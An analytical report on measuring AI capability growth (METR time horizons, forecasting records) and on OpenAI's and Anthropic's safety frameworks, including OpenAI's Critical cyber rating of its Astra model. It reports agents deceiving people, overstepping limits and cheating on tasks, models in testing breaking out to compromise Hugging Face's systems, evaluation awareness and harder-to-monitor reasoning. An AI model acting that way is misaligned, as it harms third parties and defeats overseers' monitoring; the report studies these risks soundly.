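The original study used 170 tasks and covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest, had a horizon of just under an hour. The longest horizon at any given time had doubled about every seven months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

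| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days, reusing old estimates for the earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth since 2023 looked faster on the new tasks, mainly because older models' estimates fell and newer ones' rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR believes the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledges it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The two sets also share most of their tasks, so an independent set might have changed the trend more.

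The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

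Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated the same pace in early 2026, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

### Why the strongest models are the hardest to measure

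To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. As models improve, failures become rare, and the 50% point moves towards the longest tasks in the set, of which there are few, and then past them.

If a model succeeds on about half of 31 long tasks of similar length, the usual margin of error on its success rate is about 18 percentage points either way. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that corresponds to roughly a sixfold range in the horizon. If a better model succeeds on 28 of the 31, the margin is about 10 points, so the range includes 100%. A model that never fails has no finite horizon, so the tasks set a minimum for the better model's ability but no maximum.

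Something close to this happened in February 2026, when METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and that the model solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

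Adding long tasks helps less than it seems, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the others. Most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. A horizon of "about a working week" therefore depends partly on estimates of how long people would take. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in task lengths could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

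Long tasks also give models more reason and more opportunity to cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, either to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. Some apparent successes on long tasks turned out to be cheating, so the measured task length depends on how well reviewers catch it.

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one worker typically differs from another. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks,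 a bias that could also change the doubling time.

The doubling time is more useful for deciding how soon to repeat an assessment, but a capability threshold depends on the time horizon itself. If a developer promised stronger safeguards once a model reached a horizon of 40 hours, a 2.3-fold error in that horizon would move the crossing date by more than four months, even if the doubling time were exactly right.

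### Objections to the measure

Much of the criticism concerns the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. METR has since enlarged the set and keeps some tasks private. It has also looked at other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth, though with very different horizons. The growth is therefore probably not caused by the choice of those 14 tasks, but no single horizon describes a model's general ability.

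Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so claims about exponential progress or "hitting a wall" lack a proper foundation. This is a good reason not to assume that a doubled time horizon means doubled danger, but it matters less to an assessor who only wants to know whether a new model can do something the previous one could not.

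Another complaint is that a 50% success rate is too low to be useful because real work requires greater reliability. METR answers that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that higher rates are impractical to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, because if 2% were, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

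The right success rate depends on who is using the model. On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute and the 10% horizon about 34 hours, though both figures extrapolate well beyond what the tasks can support. A hospital would care about the 99% horizon, while a thief who can try ten times and needs to succeed only once might care about the 10% horizon. Retrying has limits, since a model fails some tasks every time, but even a 50% horizon can understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

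The hardest objection to answer is that METR's tasks differ from real work. METR does not claim that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest this. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. A two-hour task in the suite is closer to what a newly hired contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored by automatic checks.

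The November update tested judgement directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, though, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomes the more creative tests and says that much more work is needed.

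OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones. Faisal also relays an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal company data to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The comparison is rough, because employees do not give models a random sample of their work, but the gap is too large to ignore. Naam thinks it has tripled since June.

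Cotra argues that task length will become a less informative measure as horizons grow, because long tasks are easier to divide. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, but a month-long software project usually breaks into parts. Once models can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, teams of them might make progress on projects of almost any size. We would then learn little more from a horizon of one year than from one of two weeks. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring how long a large human team would need.

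### A tracker with separate domains

Governments also need to know about dangers that a software test misses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated more than 30 leading models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of its testing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

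On cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, the models' average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. The Institute also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. METR's figure for models released since 2023, mostly on software tasks, was a little over four months. The two groups used different tasks and models, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between fields, but it is a reason not to apply one doubling time to every risk.

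Safeguards were improving unevenly. The Institute's testers got round the safeguards of every system they tried. But between two models released six months apart, the time they needed to do so for one kind of biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. METR's chart does not show that improvement, which could lower the risk from a model even as its time horizon grows.

A report organized by domain is harder to keep up to date than a single chart. The Institute published its report in December 2025, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the task length METR measures has since grown about tenfold.

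### How well people have forecast capability

Forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong despite the steady trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

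| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
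| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same kind of step from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

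A single mistake about how fast training methods were improving would explain all five misses in the table, so they count for less than five independent failures. Three of the five also concern work that a program can check, where progress has been fastest. The same forecasters did well on slower-moving questions. Most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Some forecasts were too fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was just over two hours. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, was also too fast. Todd puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which still makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

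Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure of about one working week is close to the top of her January range and well below her revised guess. METR had changed its tasks in between, so nobody can tell which forecast was better.

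Progress can quickly overtake even a cautious group's forecasts. In a separate set of tests, researchers measured how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters for safety because developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the new model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the tests are already close to saturation.

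### From a capability forecast to a harm forecast

Even someone who predicted all of these scores correctly would not know how much harm to expect. In the hypothetical payment-theft example, a more capable model could change every part of the expected loss, but so could other factors.

Whatever its time horizon, a model that its developer uses only internally gives outside criminals no help until it is released or stolen. Intent also matters, because most people who could commit a crime with a model's help do not want to. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws in payment software before thieves exploit them, in which case a rise in capability might even reduce losses. METR's *Progress Report* similarly considers three separate questions about agents that might act against their developers: what they can do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether an attempt would succeed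 given the monitoring in place.

These extra factors make harm much harder to forecast than capability. Suppose an analyst knows the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success each to within a factor of two. The true loss could then be anywhere from one-eighth of the forecast to eight times it, a 64-fold range. A perfect forecast of the model's skill would remove only part of that uncertainty.

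Forecasters also get less practice at predicting harm. Test scores are available within weeks of a release, so forecasters quickly find out whether a guess was wrong. Harms take longer to appear, often go unreported and have several causes. And if a company responds to a warning by strengthening its safeguards and this prevents the harm, the forecast looks mistaken.

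## A risk tier is crossed: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

Because harm is hard to forecast, several AI companies, including OpenAI, tie their precautions to what a model can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI made Astra the first model to receive the top rating in its scheme. It released Astra to the public two days later.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI published the first version of its scheme in December 2023. The second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

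OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to a severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability with tests that closely track the danger. At least one threat model must lead to harm of the required size. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or as cheaply with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

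OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five other areas, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Persuasion was in the first version, but OpenAI removed it because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

The 2021 baseline is useful because it does not rise with each new release. The last criterion is more questionable because it gives sudden harms priority over those that build up slowly.

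Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | The model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent |
| During development | Security controls; in cybersecurity, also safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against severe harm, whether or not OpenAI plans a release; development halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
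| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same requirement |

In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by developing, without human help, zero-day exploits for flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened system has strong protections. A model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

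To decide on a rating, OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a minimum, since other people may later get better performance from the model. Experts can then investigate further. Under the framework, the rating is a judgement on all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide it.

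The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

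### From a warning to a release

OpenAI made the case public on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had not yet rated the model Critical, but it tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's actions as an agent.

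Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI already had another reason for caution. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI models under internal testing had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the incident affected its development. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

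The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so it is not evidence that the threshold stopped training. The threshold most clearly affected monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models used tools, and on 7 August it added every other use of Astra with tools. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

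OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company considered the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go first to a small group of testers and later to approved defenders. The general release followed on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

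### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the test can no longer measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, warns that the score may also be inflated by contamination, because the flaws were old enough that Astra could have learned about them in training.

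OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws during the test that nobody had reported. OpenAI also retired two tests it had used for the High threshold because recent models had saturated them.

The expert assessments matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but contributed no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system, and produced a working attack on each.

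Irregular, an outside security laboratory, obtained more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and flaws of every severity. One browser and one operating system are a small sample, and a company that wanted to stay at High could have cited Irregular's results. OpenAI chose the stricter rating despite the delay and expense, which is good evidence that it applied its threshold cautiously, at least in this case.

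The warning of 7 August was precautionary too. OpenAI acted 25 days before it was confident of the rating, which limited the harm that could occur while it gathered evidence. If the fuller tests had shown that Astra was only at High, acting early would have slowed work for a few weeks. Waiting for certainty could have meant using a dangerous model under ordinary controls for most of August.

Even so, the warning came after Astra had acquired the ability. OpenAI was already using the model internally when it ran the tests that led to the warning, which took place over a few days. The company had to pause some of that internal work because its security was too weak. Testing more often during training would shorten the time that a model has crossed a risk threshold without anyone knowing.

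### OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra

OpenAI mainly argues that the rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, while the decision to release it depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. It considered whether severe harm could come from malicious people using the model or from the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to persuade it to give forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity requests designed to get past a model's training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky or bans them. Four outside firms tried to defeat the safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own testers did find new ways to get forbidden help, and the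 company added protections against those methods.

OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model so far on unauthorised actions. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. An automated monitor also checks Astra's reasoning and actions while people use it, and can stop a task.

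OpenAI also believes its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Those safeguards were off during the incident as part of the testing procedure, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* explains. The company says Astra's safeguards are stronger than those.

The argument for release also rests on benefits. OpenAI wants the public to have access to advanced AI, and it expects Astra to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. By limiting access, OpenAI aims to reduce the danger while keeping much of that benefit. Under ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required it to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% under the access OpenAI gives approved defenders.

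OpenAI accepts that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work, and that they will cause more friction at first than it intends them to in the long run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment. The company says it remains willing to slow down when protections are insufficient.

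### What the refusal figures can establish

OpenAI is right to separate a capability rating from residual risk. But the whole case for release then depends on the safeguards, and the published figures support only part of that case.

The share of requests that the model did not refuse fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. For the same number of requests from attackers, Astra would still be the more dangerous model if each success did more than about five times as much harm. The refusal figures don't measure harm per success, which is the most important comparison because Astra's greater ability is the reason for its new rating.

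Attackers can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, five would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 36% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and these figures leave out the classifiers and other protections around the model, so the true success rate for harmful requests should be much lower. The comparison may also be skewed, because OpenAI's attack programs designed many of the requests to defeat earlier models, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it would on a neutral set. To guard against a similar bias in Astra's favour, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacker it had not used in training.

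The results on unauthorised behaviour have a different weakness, evaluation awareness. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.8% of cases, up from 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its safety report to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The forum post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts the Critical rating but argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

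OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This weakens one of the protections that OpenAI strengthened because of the rating, although the monitors also check the model's actions. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors can miss misbehaviour or catch it only after the harm is done.

A model can also be dangerous without reaching the top capability tier. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the models in the Hugging Face incident did not have that rating. They were dangerous because of how they behaved in a test environment that failed to contain them. A company that relied only on the Critical threshold would have had no reason to expect trouble.

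### How a halt became a slowdown

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, the highest danger level. The framework allows the release of a Critical model on the same condition as a High one, that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI had been working on Astra's safeguards for weeks before it confirmed the rating.

OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with the framework's rule on development. Under that rule, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning, OpenAI was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules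 post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then the company had paused some training and resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

OpenAI can reply that Astra had no Critical rating until 1 September, and that its announcement that day set out what the safeguards had to achieve. It can also point to another passage of the framework that calls for extra safeguards during development and does not mention a halt. Both readings are reasonable, but an if-then commitment is meant to settle the response before a valuable product depends on it. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold by April 2025, yet it worked out most of the response in the weeks when it was preparing Astra for sale.

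The short interval between rating and release also limited outside scrutiny. Some outside organisations tested Astra beforehand, but everyone else received the detailed safety report on the day the model came out, so the wider research community could not challenge the case for the safeguards before release. A fixed period between publishing that case and releasing a Critical model would allow such a challenge, though defenders would get the model a little later.

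### A company that sets its own exam

OpenAI chose the thresholds, designed many of the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Its biological tests show how much judgement this involves. Astra scored below all four marks that would have suggested a Critical rating in biology. Its closest score was 0.53, against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary. For three of the four tests, it says setting a mark was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A different mark could be just as defensible and could change what OpenAI has to do next.

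*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, graded the self-made frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and the last column below combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

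| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median company | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 38% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 35% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall and first in two of the four groups, but SaferAI found the same gaps at OpenAI as at most of its competitors. No company scored above 10% for commitments to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning.

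OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't set a clear threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained in 2025 that even the High standard was very vague, and that nobody could tell what level of assurance would be enough. In Astra's case, readers can learn that 91.5% of the test requests failed, but not whether 85% would have been too low for release.

The grades measure only written promises, and SaferAI helped write those of G42, which came third. A company's conduct can differ from its promises. With Astra, OpenAI was stricter than its written promises required when it acted on a mere possibility, and arguably more lenient than they allowed when it let some development continue.

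Competition could loosen the rules further, because the framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI would again decide whether it had met them. Some proposals would have governments define hazard levels instead, which would at least prevent companies that profit from passing a limit from setting it themselves.

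For now, a rating has meaning only within one company's scheme. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back Astra, Anthropic announced that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic had already dropped its earlier commitment to pause. The two companies were applying different rules to different models, so the public could not tell from their announcements which was taking the greater risk.

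## From fixed safety levels to recurring risk reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it introduced in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own framework. Under the original policy, Anthropic set in advance the safeguards for different levels of capability. Since February 2026 it has instead published periodic reports in which it rates the risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them.

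### Safety levels and the promise to stop

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, it needed a stricter set of safeguards. Each set corresponded to an "AI Safety Level", or ASL. ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such capable models would need.

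The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a further commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This meant the company would have to pause if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready.

Anthropic relaxed parts of this scheme well before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

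To meet ASL-3, Anthropic developed better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

### Why Anthropic gave up the levels

Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

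The same difficulty arose with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold. The assessments had also become more subjective than the company wanted.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its uncertainty weakened the case for action, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic might also be unable to implement, on its own, some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels. It cited RAND, a US research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

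The remaining reason was competition. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The old design had another weakness that Anthropic's announcement does not list. When a threshold is vague and crossing it could halt a product, a company has a financial reason to decide that its model is still below the threshold. Anthropic came close to making this point when it noted that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Removing the automatic pause gives a company less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, but it also means that admitting it has fewer consequences.

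### The reporting cycle

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, covers four threats:

- **Non-novel weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons:** a model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
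- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings:** a model with wide access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- **Automated research and development:** AI replaces or dramatically accelerates large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

Cyberattacks are not on the list, although they were the reason OpenAI held back Astra.

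For each threat, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. One goal was to build an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The system had to match everything that participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses, could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early.

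Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company analyses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and considers whether its models have crossed the threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also review what has happened since the previous report, including changes to its safeguards, missed roadmap goals and decisions to use new models internally.

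A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model poses a greater risk, so employees could be using it for some time before then. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, is an early example of an assessment devoted to one model.

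The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors, must also approve it. Anthropic must still state the absolute risk. This partly addresses the problem of ten developers each reporting a small addition to a growing total, because readers would at least see that the total was high.

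Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. It will delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably when pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

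### What counts as doubling the pace of research

Anthropic would consider the automated research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seemed likely to speed progress up even more. To count as doubled, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work.

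The policy illustrates a doubled rate with an example. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient. The effective scale of their models then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, and not 18-fold. If r is the speed of progress relative to normal, then

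growth in one year = 9^r

| Speed relative to normal (r) | Growth in effective scale in a year | Time to grow 9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 12 months |
| 1.3 | 17-fold | About 9 months |
| 2 | 81-fold | 6 months |
| 3 | 729-fold | 4 months |

A year with an 18-fold gain would therefore be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

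In July, Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies when progress would otherwise have slowed. If progress without AI would have fallen to 3-fold a year and AI brings it back to 9-fold, AI has doubled the rate, fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration and this trend might just continue. That aim is reasonable, but a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and the pace could rise very quickly if whatever was slowing progress went away.

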